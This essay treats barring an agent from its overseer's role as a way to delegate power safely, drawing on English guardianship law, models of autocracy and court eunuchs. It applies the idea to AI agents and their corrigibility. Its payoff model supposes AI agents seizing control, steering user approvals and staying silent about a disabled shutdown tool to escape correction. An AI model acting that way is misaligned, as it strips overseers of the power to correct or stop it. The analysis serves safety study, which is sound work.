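# Barring AI agents from their overseer's role: blocked succession paths as a way to delegate power safely

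## What it means to bar an agent from its overseer's role

A blocked succession path is an arrangement in which one party holds real power on behalf of another but can never take the other's position. Rulers and courts of law have relied on such arrangements for centuries, mostly without a common name for them. They have a new use now that people give artificial intelligence (AI) systems access to their email and money but still want to be able to correct those systems or switch them off. The idea has no founding text and draws on property law, political economy, history, computer security and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

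### Guardians in socage

The clearest legal case concerns orphans who owned land. In England, a child might inherit land in socage, the ordinary free tenure, under which the holder owed rent or some fixed service but no military duty. A guardian looked after the child and the land until the child turned fourteen. According to the jurist William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, which began to appear in 1765, the guardian was the nearest relative who could not possibly inherit the land. If the land had come down from the father, the mother's brother could be guardian because he could never inherit it, but the father's brother could not, because he might one day do so.

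The rule was meant to remove temptation. A guardian had charge of both the child and the land, and a guardian who was also the next heir would gain the land if the child died. Blackstone wanted "no temptation, nor even suspicion of temptation", so the rule excluded honest heirs too, and nobody had to prove anything against them. He cites two earlier judges, Sir John Fortescue and Sir Edward Coke, who compared giving an orphan to the next heir to giving a lamb to a wolf to devour. He also found the rule in ancient Greece, where Solon forbade anyone to be guardian to a child whose estate he would inherit if the child died.

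Roman lawyers did the opposite. They gave the child to the next heir, presuming that he would take the best care of an estate he expected to own. According to Blackstone, they boasted of this as "summa providentia", the height of foresight. The rule makes some sense, because an heir who lets the barn roof fall in damages his own inheritance, whereas the mother's brother loses only his good name by neglect, and whatever a court makes him repay. Blackstone answered that the heir's concern is for the estate, which he inherits only if the child dies.

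Blackstone argues from motive alone and cites no cases of murdered wards or neglected farms to support either prediction. Both sides have a point, because the prospect of inheriting gives a guardian a reason to look after the land and a reason to wish the child dead. The English preference makes sense if murder is a worse danger than neglect, and it probably is, since a neglected farm can recover. English lawyers did not treat the rule as absolute, though. A statute of Charles II's reign let a father name a guardian in his will, and he could choose anyone except a Roman Catholic who refused to attend Anglican services. A father who trusted his brother could therefore appoint him, even if the brother stood to inherit the land if the child died.

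The guardian had to be unable to inherit, but the rule also required him to be next of kin, so that he would have some family feeling for the child. Counsel argued over both requirements in *Mills v. McAllister*, heard in the North Carolina Superior Court in 1796. James McAllister had died and left a child no more than a year old. The child's paternal uncle asked for the guardianship, the county court gave it to an unrelated neighbor named Mills, and the dispute came up on appeal. Taylor, arguing for Mills, relied on the common-law rule because the uncle would take at least part of a valuable estate if the child died. General Davie, for the uncle, replied that the same rule called for the next of blood, which excluded Mills. Davie added that if the uncle kept the profits, the child could demand an account of them at fourteen and choose a new guardian.

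The judges held that neither half bound them. Landowners in North Carolina now held their land outright, with no tenure, and a 1762 statute let the courts appoint any guardian they thought proper and remove one who misbehaved. The judges also pointed out defects in the old rule. The nearest relative who could not inherit was often unfit. And where a child had land from both sides of the family, every relative stood to inherit some of it, so custody went to whichever of them got hold of the child first.

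The judges dropped the rule but kept the reason for it. They would not, "out of prudence", appoint the next heir to a large estate as guardian if someone equally qualified was willing to serve. Mills was willing and stood to inherit nothing. He also lived near the land, so word of any misconduct would reach the court, while the uncle lived four or five hundred miles away in another state. The judges also gave great weight to the fact that the uncle was already claiming part of the estate, a tract that he and other relatives had signed over to the dead father, and as guardian would have had custody of the papers that proved the child's title. This answered Davie's argument about a later account, because a right to call the guardian to account is of little use if he has had thirteen years alone with the evidence. The court appointed Mills and took a bond from him.

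### Agents and overseers

An agent here is a person or AI system to which somebody delegates power. The overseer is whoever may instruct, correct, replace or shut down the agent, and the overseer's role is the position that carries those powers, whoever holds it. The ward and the Court of Chancery each held some of these powers over an English guardian. The ward could choose a new guardian at fourteen and demand an account on coming of age, and in the meantime the court could punish or remove a guardian who abused the trust. If the guardian was also the ward's heir, the ward's death would put him in the ward's position, with no ward left to call him to account.

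Writers on AI use "agent" more narrowly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, and takes a high-level goal from a person. The system breaks the goal into smaller tasks, acts through software tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. Under this definition, people check on the system far less often than it acts.

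OpenAI's Dots fit this description. OpenAI launched these personal assistants inside ChatGPT in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user has connected. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the dot may do on its own, reviews its work and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a system in which the dot can pay without access to the card details, and each purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan.

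The user fills the overseer's role for a dot by setting its goals and permissions, approving its spending, and pausing it. Others also oversee the dot. In a company, an administrator can decide whether employees have dots at all, and OpenAI controls the underlying model.

An agent can have power without having its overseer's role. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. That dot has power over its user's money, and it could handle far larger sums without taking on any of the user's role. It would begin to hold that role if it could approve the request itself, widen its own permissions, or disable the user's ability to pause it, even if the account stayed in the user's name. This distinction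 may be hard to maintain in practice, because OpenAI wants the agents to have more control over purchases in time, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Users can delegate more power and keep their role by raising a spending limit that they can lower again, but they give away part of the role if they let the agent set the limit.

A blocked succession path is an arrangement under which the agent can never come to hold its overseer's role, and the bar is the rule or fact that blocks the path. An overseer can bar an agent who might otherwise have succeeded to the role, or choose one whose path is already blocked. The English guardianship rule worked in the second way. The father's brother remained the heir, and the law made somebody else the child's guardian.

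Barring an AI agent from its overseer's role is meant to make the agent more corrigible, that is, more disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseer without resisting or manipulating. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes the idea of corrigibility from Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 asked that agents not only obey an off switch but also, among other things, be honest with the overseer and tend to repair broken safety measures. The paper itself addresses the narrower problem of designing agents that do not try to prevent people from asking them to shut down.

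### The argument for the bar

The reasoning that connects the guardian to the AI agent has three premises:

1. Agents turn on their overseers partly in order to take their place.
2. A bar removes that prize.
3. An agent without that prize has less reason to resist correction.

If all three hold, a barred agent should be easier to correct and shut down than an otherwise similar agent with an open path.

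Political economists have studied the first premise in dictatorships. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a model, written with co-authors, whose "peculiar feature" is that the agent can try to become the principal, their term for the overseer, through a palace or military coup. The word "partly" in the premise matters because the agent's own ambition is not the only danger. In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin, whose work Gehlbach's model builds on, argue that a competent vizier is risky because he is better at telling one potential plotter from another. He can therefore profit by siding with the right usurper, and he need not want the throne for himself. In their account, weak rulers respond by hiring mediocre but loyal subordinates, giving up competence for safety.

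It is not obvious why an AI agent would want its overseer's role. The most likely reason is that whoever holds the role decides whether a task continues, which makes the role useful to almost any agent with a task to finish. On this view, the agent wants the role as a means to something else, and if it cannot have the role, it may look for other means.

This is also a reason to doubt the second premise. A bar removes the incentive of holding the role, but an agent could still gain indirect control by directing or choosing whoever holds it. The mother's brother could never own the land, but he might still run it for his own benefit through a timid ward. A dot that cannot approve a purchase might still present its purchases so persuasively that its user approves every one.

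The third premise is only that the agent has "less reason" to resist, and it should not be stronger. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains why. Persistence makes an agent useful on a long project, since the agent has to get past setbacks without giving up. But an agent that is too persistent may treat a shutdown order as another setback, simply because it wants to finish, even if it doesn't want anybody's position. The paper suggests, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, leaving the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it might treat a correction as information about that goal. A bar on succession does not address persistence. How much the bar helps therefore depends on how much of the agent's reason to resist came from the prospect of taking its overseer's role, and on what else the agent stands to gain or lose.

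### Punishment, monitoring and good character

Overseers have other ways to keep agents in line, and it is easy to confuse them with a bar because they usually come together.

Punishment leaves the overseer's role open to the agent but penalizes attempts to take it. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator can punish a plotter only if the dictator survives the plot, so the threat is weakest against the act the dictator fears most. A bar avoids this problem when someone other than the overseer enforces it. For example, an English court would have refused the land to the mother's brother whether or not the child was alive to object.

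Monitoring changes what the overseer knows. Blackstone reports that many guardians of large estates accounted every year to the officers of Chancery, and the judges in North Carolina liked Mills partly because he lived where they would hear about him. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before the agent acts. An agent monitored in these ways can still have every hope of taking over. Monitoring makes the attempt easier to catch, provided that somebody can still act on the report. A bar is meant to reduce the agent's motive to try in the first place, so that there are fewer attempts to catch.

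A bar is a fact about an agent's position rather than its character. An honest uncle is safe even if he is the heir, while one who isn't the heir can still steal the rents if he is dishonest. For an AI agent, the counterpart of good character is valuing its own correctability. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers what could make a superintelligent agent accept constraints. The agent might hold the right values, which the paper calls "the alignment problem restated, not resolved". Its architecture might make the constraints impossible to get around, or it might lack the ability to get around them. The paper also leaves room for an agent that reasons its own way to endorsing correction. A bar can rely on architecture or inability, but it does not give the agent the right values. An agent that obeys because it has nothing to gain by rebelling may stop once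 rebelling would benefit it, and is not corrigible in the full sense.

### Kinds of bar

People have built bars out of quite different materials, and five kinds cover most of the cases:

- A status bar excludes the agent because of who or what it is, as birth into the wrong side of the family kept the mother's brother from the land.
- A separate career ladder lets the agent rise, but only along a line of promotion that stops short of the overseer's post.
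- A time limit ends the agent's tenure on a date that the agent cannot move.
- Permissions and law withhold the passwords, access rights or legal standing that the agent would need in order to act as overseer.
- Limited ability leaves the agent unable to do the overseer's work even if the post were open, and an AI developer can bring this about on purpose through capability restriction, by building the system without the abilities in question.

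## How the bar changes an agent's incentives

A bar makes disloyalty less rewarding, so its effect depends on what else an agent could gain by being disloyal. Let L be the value to an agent of staying loyal to its overseer. For a ruler's deputy, L consists of pay, safety and some hope of promotion, while for an AI agent it might be the chance to continue its task.

The agent could instead try to remove the overseer and take the role. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agent suffers a loss c, which might be execution for a deputy and shutdown or retraining for an AI system. If it succeeds, the agent holds the role, with its income and powers, which is worth H. The agent is also free from correction, because nobody is left who can overrule it or switch it off, and this freedom is worth F.

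The agent could also leave the overseer in place and try for indirect control, which is worth D and which it achieves with probability q. It does not get F this way, because an overseer who is still in office might one day object. The agent therefore compares three values:

- staying loyal: L
- seizing the role: p(H + F) − (1 − p)c
- seeking indirect control: qD − (1 − q)c

### A worked example

Suppose that L is 10, H is 60, F is 20 and c is 30, and that a seizure has an even chance of success. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Trying to seize the role is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 30 = 25, while staying loyal is worth 10. If indirect control is worth 50 and succeeds with probability 0.6, trying for it is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18, so the agent tries to seize the role.

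With a bar, the agent can never hold the role, so H falls to 0 and removing the overseer is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5.

| What the agent does | No bar | Bar | Bar that also ends hope of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Removes the overseer | 25 | −5 | −5 |
| Seeks indirect control | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The bar has turned the agent's best option into its worst, but the agent is still disloyal, because indirect control is worth 18 to it and loyalty only 10. The agent would choose loyalty only if q, the probability that indirect control succeeds, were below (L + c)/(D + c), which here is 40/80, or 0.5.

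The bar also fails if F is large enough. An agent that badly wants to be free from correction might remove its overseer even though someone else, or nobody, will hold the role afterwards. In the example, removal beats loyalty once F exceeds 50, and also beats indirect control once F exceeds 66. An AI agent that wants only to finish its task could fit this case, with a low H and a high F.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of the bar. If part of the agent's reward for loyalty was the hope of succeeding its overseer, the bar removes that part. Suppose L falls from 10 to 6. The agent then stays loyal only if q is below 36/80, or 0.45, and it will remove its overseer for an F of just over 42. A forfeiture rule, which bars only an agent that removed the previous holder of the role, would avoid this drawback because it sets H to 0 for a usurper without changing an honest deputy's prospects.

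A bar can deter a seizure without being perfect. If the agent believes that the bar will fail half the time, holding the role is worth 30 in expectation. Seizing it is then worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10, the same as loyalty, so in this example a bar that the agent expects to fail less often than that is enough to deter it. This assumes that the agent can't tell in advance when the bar will fail. An agent that can tell will wait to seize the role until the bar is about to fail.

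In another respect, the example makes the bar look too effective. It assumes that an agent loses the same 30 for a failed attempt at indirect control as for a failed coup, but a deputy whose advice the ruler ignores has usually lost nothing. If the agent loses nothing by failing, indirect control is worth 30 at the original odds, and loyalty is the better choice only if q is below 0.2. An overseer who relies on a bar therefore also needs a way to notice when the agent is steering the decisions.

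This analysis assumes an agent that weighs expected payoffs. Palace deputies did so only roughly, and AI agents may not do so at all. The arithmetic shows which quantities matter, but nobody has measured them for an AI agent.

### Why weak rulers hire mediocre viziers

Rulers without a reliable bar have had to protect themselves in other ways, such as by hiring less able people. Egorov and Sonin's paper on dictators and their viziers contained the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, according to Gehlbach. In that model, an able vizier is riskier because he can pick the right usurper to join.

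An example with made-up numbers shows why that ability is dangerous. Suppose half of all plotters are strong and win 80% of the time if the vizier joins them, while the other half are weak and win 20% of the time. The vizier gets 40 for backing a winner, loses 30 for backing a loser, and gets 10 for staying loyal. A mediocre vizier can't tell the two kinds of plotter apart, so he estimates a 50% chance of success. That makes treason worth 5 on average, less than the 10 he gets for loyalty, so he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell that joining a weak plotter is worth −16 and joining a strong one is worth 26, so he refuses the weak and joins the strong. He therefore stays loyal when the plot would probably have failed anyway and betrays his ruler when his help makes the plot likely to succeed.

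A strong ruler does not have this problem. If even the strong plotters win only 40% of the time, joining one is worth −2, so an able vizier who knows the odds stays loyal. Strong rulers can therefore have competent viziers at no extra risk, while weak rulers have to choose between competence and loyalty.

Choosing loyal subordinates over competent ones can leave a ruler unable to survive a crisis. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who put incompetent loyalists in crucial positions and whose government and army collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion in 2003. In the paper's model, a dictator faces repeated crises, some of which will destroy the regime unless a skilled lieutenant deals with them. If the threats are that serious and the dictator can purge lieutenants, the dictator always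 prefers a competent one.

This contradicts the idea that rulers choose mediocre subordinates to secure loyalty, partly because the models assume different things about what rulers know. Egorov and Sonin's ruler can see how able a candidate is. The dictator in Shih and colleagues' model learns a lieutenant's skill only by watching him handle a crisis, and then dismisses him if he proves weak. The dictator keeps the able lieutenants, but each crisis they resolve gives them more followers and more knowledge of how the regime works. Up to a certain number of crises, a lieutenant is no danger. After one more, neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and after another, the lieutenant can certainly overthrow the dictator. In terms of the payoffs above, p rises with every job well done, so an overseer can't assess the risk only once, at appointment.

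Rulers can also deter disloyalty with harsher punishment. In the worked example, raising the penalty c from 30 to just over 60 would make loyalty the agent's best option even without a bar, because it would deter both seizure and indirect control. In theory this is better than the bar, which deters only seizure. But it works only if the overseer detects a failed attempt and can punish it, and it has side effects. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes, which leads the ruler to put more weight on loyalty and less on competence. They offer this as an explanation for disastrous decisions such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop.

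Barring the vizier from the throne would do little for the weak ruler in Egorov and Sonin's original model, because the vizier betrays him by selling his help to someone else. A eunuch, whom custom kept from the throne, could still take a usurper's money.

### Deputies who can become the ruler

A bar matters much more if the deputy wants to become ruler himself. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja have modeled this case. According to Gehlbach, their model differs from Egorov and Sonin's in three ways. The ruler can choose to have no deputy, the danger comes from the deputy himself, and the game continues after a coup, so a deputy who takes power becomes a ruler who must decide whether to trust a deputy of his own.

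In economics, a relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they want the relationship to continue. In an ordinary firm, an employee whose boss breaks such an agreement can quit. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) points out that a dictator may treat quitting as a betrayal and punish it with prison or death. A deputy's only real alternative to putting up with whatever the dictator does may then be a coup. In the paper's model, the threat of a coup punishes a ruler who breaks promises. An attempted coup succeeds with some probability, and if it does, the game starts again with the deputy as ruler.

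Able deputies bring in more money for the ruler but are also more dangerous. According to the model summary in *Models of Autocracy* (2026), an American Economic Association conference programme, they are a greater coup threat and also have more to gain from a coup, because they would be better at preventing coups once in power. In the notation above, ability raises both p and H, since an able deputy is more likely to win the throne and to keep it.

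The model produces three kinds of relationship between ruler and deputy, and Gehlbach names each after a historical figure.

Some rulers have no deputy. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own minister of defense. A ruler is likely to go without a deputy if he is too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power, because he would have to give a deputy so much of his income to prevent a coup that having one wouldn't be worthwhile. The same is true if the throne is very lucrative, since any deputy would be tempted to take it.

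Other rulers have a deputy but avoid both the worst and the best candidates. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man. Leon Trotsky called him "mediocrity personified", which Gehlbach thinks is a little unfair, though he agrees that Molotov was less able than Trotsky. A deputy like this is competent enough to be useful, and the ruler can still keep him loyal.

The third kind pairs a very able ruler with a very able deputy. Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü, a diplomat and military strategist, for most of his fifteen years in power in Turkey. Atatürk could do this because he was so capable himself, and Gehlbach adds that he was lucky to have someone like İnönü available. Such partnerships are rare, and this one did not depend on a bar, since İnönü was allowed to become president and did succeed Atatürk.

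### What a bar would do to the ruler and the deputy

If this model included a bar, a deputy could overthrow the ruler but never rule. The consequences below are inferences from the model's logic, not results that Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja report.

First, the bar makes able deputies much safer to hire. Suppose a deputy is abler than the agent in the worked example, with a 0.7 chance of a successful coup, and values the throne at 80. If F is still 20 and c is still 30, a coup is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30, or 61, to him, and the ruler has to offer more than that to keep him loyal. With the bar, the coup is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or 5. A ruler who could not have offered more than 61 can now keep him loyal by offering 10. Rulers in Amin's position might find it worthwhile to have a deputy at all, and rulers in Stalin's could choose someone better than Molotov.

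The bar makes able deputies safe to hire, but it also removes their means of holding the ruler to a bargain. Before the bar, a ruler who paid this deputy less than 61 could expect a coup. After it, a coup is worth only 5 to the deputy, so a ruler who promised him 10 can pay 6 without expecting one. An able person who expects this may refuse the job or insist on payment in advance. If he takes the job, he may do as little as he can get away with.

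Research on power sharing suggests that this is a serious drawback. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a power-sharing deal between a ruler and a challenger requires a way to enforce it as well as a division of the spoils. But the power that helps a challenger defend what the ruler promised can also help it attack the ruler. Jack Paine calls this the "threat-enhancing effect" in an abstract for the same American Economic Association session. In his analysis, a ruler may therefore prefer risking a revolt to sharing power peacefully.

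A bar is meant to get around this problem by leaving the deputy his power but preventing him from becoming ruler. It only partly succeeds, because a deputy who can't profit from a coup can't threaten one very convincingly. The ruler would need another way to make his promises believable, most obviously through whoever enforces the bar. Pantoja and colleagues say that deputies get their chance to usurp where no strong and interested third party backs the ruler's position. A third party strong enough to keep a deputy off the throne might also be strong enough to make the ruler pay him. The English courts did something like this for guardians and wards, although a dictator is unlikely to tolerate such a court.

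It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents, because nobody pays them in the ordinary sense. It would matter if developers relied on promises, such as offering an agent continued operation in return for honesty about its own mistakes. A barred agent would have little means of enforcing such a promise, so it would have less reason to believe it.

Mutual need can keep a deputy loyal without a bar. In Shih and colleagues' model, the dictator and the lieutenant have different skills, and a lieutenant strong enough to take over may hold back because he expects to need the dictator's skill in a future crisis. The dictator knows this, so he has less reason to purge him. Shih and colleagues also find that purges are less likely if a dictator can trust that losing office won't mean losing everything, and suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous retirement benefits for senior officials helped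 keep Chinese politics fairly stable.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) makes a related point about armies. Officers who seize power also inherit the government's enemies, so a serious outside threat makes taking power less attractive. In both cases H is already low, so a bar would have less to remove.

### Subordinates who expect to take over

The hope of succession can also do good, and economists who study companies have made the best case for leaving the path open. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011) argues that subordinates who expect to run a company one day protect it from its current leader. Companies do have usurpers too, and Shih and colleagues mention Steve Jobs, who looked to John Sculley of Pepsi-Cola to run Apple and left in 1985 after the company's executives began to phase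 him out.

The model has a chief executive who is about to retire and a young manager who will succeed him. The chief executive is entirely selfish and can take whatever cash the firm produces this year. But that amount depends partly on how hard the manager works at learning the business. She gets none of the cash and works only because she will inherit the firm. If she sees him stripping it, she stops trying and there is less for him to take. He therefore invests in the firm's future to keep her motivated.

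In symbols, the firm starts with capital k₀, the chief executive leaves behind capital k, and the manager puts in effort s, which also costs her s. The firm produces cash C(k₀, s) this year. Next year it will be worth V(k, s) to the manager, and r is the discount rate. The two of them choose as follows:

- the chief executive picks k to maximize C(k₀, s) − (k − k₀)
- the manager picks s to maximize V(k, s)/(1 + r) − s

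The chief executive keeps investing until another dollar left in the firm brings in only one more dollar of cash this year through the manager's extra effort. He would invest nothing if his investment didn't affect her effort. It does affect it as long as capital and learning make each other more valuable, because a manager who knows the business well then gains more from inheriting a well-equipped firm.

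The model has no bar. If one were added, the manager could never become chief executive and would inherit nothing, so V would be zero for her whatever she did, and she would make no effort. The chief executive would then have nobody to motivate and would take everything. The Roman lawyers who put the next heir in charge of a ward's land relied on the same kind of self-interest, though that heir looked after the estate directly.

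Acharya and colleagues checked their assumption about promotion against data on the 1,500 American companies in a Standard & Poor's index. Nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the firm's other top four executives the year before. Those other executives were on average four years younger than the chief executive, and at least one of them stayed from one year to the next 95% of the time, compared with 83% for chief executives. Many senior managers therefore have good reason to expect promotion and to care about the firm's future. The model predicts that this expectation has a restraining effect, but these data do not show that it does.

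The restraint also works best when the chief executive and the manager each do a substantial share of the work. A chief executive who does nearly everything doesn't need the manager's effort, so he has no reason to invest for her sake. If the manager does nearly everything, she learns little she can use as chief executive, because the next manager will be doing the work by then. The restraint is unnecessary if the person in charge already cares about the long term, as the founder of a family firm might.

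The paper also identifies conditions under which the mechanism breaks down, so that a bar would do little to reduce the manager's effort. She would make the effort without any hope of promotion if the chief executive could pay her fully for this year's work, or if other firms would reward her for what she had learned. In either case, though, a bar would not restore the check on the chief executive. Promotion matters most where the work is hard to measure and the skills are of no use anywhere else. Law firms, where associates work long hours in the hope of becoming senior partners, come close to this, although a good lawyer can usually find another firm.

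The first half of the objection might not apply to an AI agent, because its training could make it work hard with no prospect of promotion. The second half concerns the loss of a check on the overseer. The manager in the model restrains her boss by withholding effort, which Acharya and colleagues compare to "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike". An AI agent that did the same would be resisting its overseer, which a corrigible agent is not supposed to do. People who want corrigible agents may be glad to lose this check, but then something else has to restrain a greedy or incompetent overseer.

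### Disloyalty without a seizure

An agent can also betray its overseer by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, observes that a dictator's army can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by staying in its barracks while a popular uprising or rebellion brings the dictator down.

Paine argues that the second danger is the main reason for dictators to fear a competent army, because new rulers also need soldiers and such an army often survives a change of regime intact. Suppose serving the present dictator is worth 10 to the officers, serving the rebels would be worth 6, and fighting the rebels would reduce the officers' payoff by 5. Even if victory is certain, the officers get only 5 by fighting and 6 by standing aside. A bar that sets H to 0 doesn't affect this choice, because the officers don't want the throne or need to control whoever holds it.

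Paine's account also reverses the usual advice that a ruler facing a strong outside threat should accept the risk of a coup and build a competent army. Paine argues that a competent army is no use if it won't fight, and that it will reliably fight only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime. In the example, rebels who planned to disband the army would reduce the value to the officers of standing aside from 6 to 0, so the officers would fight. This army is loyal because it shares the ruler's fate, and a bar does not create that shared fate. A bar could even weaken it, since a deputy who can never rise to the top has less to lose when the regime falls.

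The same problem could arise with AI agents. Suppose an agent notices that another program has disabled the tool its overseer uses to shut it down. The agent took no part in this and would gain no role from it, but if it says nothing, it escapes correction at no risk to itself. It gains F without making an attempt that could fail, so p and c don't affect its decision. Soares and colleagues asked that a corrigible agent tend to repair broken safety measures, but merely barring an agent from its overseer's role gives it no particular reason to do so.

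## Eunuchs and slave soldiers: servants who were barred from the throne

Rulers who wanted capable deputies but feared for their thrones often gave power to men who were barred from the throne. Emperors in China and Constantinople relied on eunuchs. Muslim rulers bought foreign boys in slave markets and raised them as soldiers. Eunuchs seldom took the throne themselves, although some decided who sat on it. The Mamluks, an army of slave soldiers in Egypt, seized the throne and kept it for 267 years.

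### Why rulers trusted eunuchs

Several things kept a court eunuch from taking the throne. He could not father an heir, so he could not found a dynasty in the usual way. He was often a foreigner and a former slave, with no relatives at court. The ruler gave him his rank and could quickly take it away. In many countries, custom also barred eunuchs from reigning.

Eunuchs in the later Roman Empire faced all of these obstacles and were still very powerful. In *Eunuchs in Politics in the Later Roman Empire*, Hopkins (1963) notes how often writers of the time complained that the chief eunuch, not the emperor or his nobles, really ran the eastern half of the empire. Most of the eunuchs came from beyond the frontier because Roman law forbade castration on Roman soil. The operation was extremely dangerous, and the emperor Justinian cited one case in which 87 of 90 victims died.

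The eunuchs' power came largely from their access to the emperor. Court ritual cut him off from his subjects, but the grand chamberlain, the eunuch who ran the imperial bedchamber, could walk in freely. Other people paid for his department's goodwill. Under Justinian, the proconsul of Asia owed the bedchamber's accountants 63 gold coins, and an ordinary governor owed them 9. When Theodosius I accused a governor named Gerontius of corruption, Gerontius barely escaped, by putting his whole fortune at the eunuchs' disposal.

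Emperors may have allowed this because a eunuch was not eligible to replace them, which removes the main danger in Gehlbach's model. The church historian Philostorgius, whom Hopkins quotes, reasoned similarly about Eutropius, the eunuch who dominated the court of the emperor Arcadius in the 390s. He wrote that castration had ended Eutropius's hopes of becoming emperor, so Eutropius persuaded Arcadius to make him patrician and consul instead. Philostorgius could only guess at Eutropius's motives, but if he was right, the bar redirected Eutropius's ambition without reducing it. Eutropius fell from power in 399, the year of his consulship, and the government ordered the cities to take down all his statues.

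The sociologist Lewis Coser, who had written about the political uses of eunuchs in 1964, stressed their isolation more than their ineligibility for the throne. *The Alien as a Servant of Power* (Coser 1972) extends the argument to men who were not eunuchs. In Coser's account, rulers who want to escape the limits set by nobles and officials turn to aliens with no roots in the country. His examples are the court Jews, who financed and supplied German princes, and Christian converts to Islam who served the Ottoman sultans. Hopkins had already compared eunuchs with court Jews. Contemporaries called both groups greedy, arrogant and ambitious, and he concludes that these supposed traits came from their shared social position and had little to do with castration. Both groups were also blamed for their masters' unpopular decisions.

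Coser's alien is loyal because he has nobody else to turn to, while Philostorgius's eunuch is safe because he can't have the throne. Hopkins puts more weight on the emperor's seclusion and his struggle with the nobility, which better explain why eunuchs were useful and powerful than why they were loyal. The difference between isolation and ineligibility matters most once a servant has an army. A servant who is loyal only because he is isolated might take the throne once he has enough comrades, as slave soldiers did in thirteenth-century Egypt. A servant who is ineligible has to rule through somebody else, as eunuchs did through emperors in ninth-century China.

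### How eunuchs came to command the Tang palace army

Taizong, the second emperor of China's Tang dynasty (618–907), wanted eunuchs to guard gates, sweep courtyards and serve food, and ordered that none rise above the third of the nine official ranks. A century later, more than a thousand eunuchs reportedly wore the purple and crimson robes of the top five ranks, but they did not yet control the government.

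Michael Hoeckelmann, in a chapter of *Celibate and Childless Men in Power* (Höfert, Mesley and Tolino, 2018), traces that control to a rebellion. In 755 a frontier general named An Lushan turned his army against the court and declared himself emperor. The war lasted eight years and left the provinces in the hands of military commanders who obeyed the court when it suited them. When the capital came under attack again in 763, most of these commanders waited to see who would win. A eunuch named Yu Chao'en, whose job was to watch a frontier force called the Army of Divine Strategies, took command of it and rescued the emperor. He escorted him back to the capital, Chang'an, and quartered the army in the palace.

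The emperor had Yu killed in 770, and generals led the palace army for a while. In 783, soldiers mutinied in Chang'an, and hardly any of the guards came when Emperor Dezong called for them. Eunuchs fled the city with him, and he later put eunuchs in command of the palace army. This was reasonable, because Dezong had learned that generals might not come to his defense, and An Lushan's rebellion had shown that a general might try to replace the dynasty, which a eunuch could not do.

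Emperors also knew their eunuchs well. Tang princes spent most of their childhood confined to the palace with women and eunuchs. The University of Arkansas' *Impotent Power* reports that the historian Henry Tsai traces emperors' trust in eunuchs to this upbringing. In Tsai's account, a eunuch of thirteen or fourteen plays with a prince of five or six, and when the prince becomes emperor, his old playmate is suddenly one of his closest confidants.

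By the early ninth century, two eunuchs commanded the palace army and others supervised the armies in the provinces. Two more, the Commissioners for State Secrets, carried papers between the emperor and his ministers, which allowed them to read everything the ministers proposed and later to issue imperial edicts of their own. Custom still barred eunuchs from becoming emperor, but it did not stop them from holding several of their overseer's powers, including command of the palace army and the ability to give orders in his name.

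### Choosing and removing emperors

In the ninth century the palace army deposed or killed several emperors. In January 827 a group of eunuchs murdered the teenage emperor Jingzong, who was quick to punish his attendants, and chose one of his uncles to succeed him. Other eunuchs called in the army, killed the murderers and the uncle, and put Jingzong's brother Wenzong on the throne.

The eunuchs had put Wenzong on the throne, but he wanted to be rid of them. In 835 he and his minister Li Xun set a trap. They announced that sweet dew, a lucky omen, had appeared at a guards' headquarters near the audience hall, and sent the eunuch commanders to inspect it, where armed men were hiding. The eunuchs noticed the men, ran back and carried the emperor off into the inner palace. Their troops then slaughtered ministers and officials. Hoeckelmann observes in the volume by Höfert and colleagues that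 the eunuchs' survival now depended on using the emperor as a bargaining chip.

Qiu Shiliang, one of the commanders who escaped the trap, also helped choose the next emperor. When Wenzong died in 840, Qiu and a fellow commander set aside the crown prince and enthroned another brother, Wuzong. But Wuzong steadily reduced Qiu's influence, and Qiu retired three years later. Choosing his own overseer gave a eunuch power only while that overseer stayed grateful or afraid.

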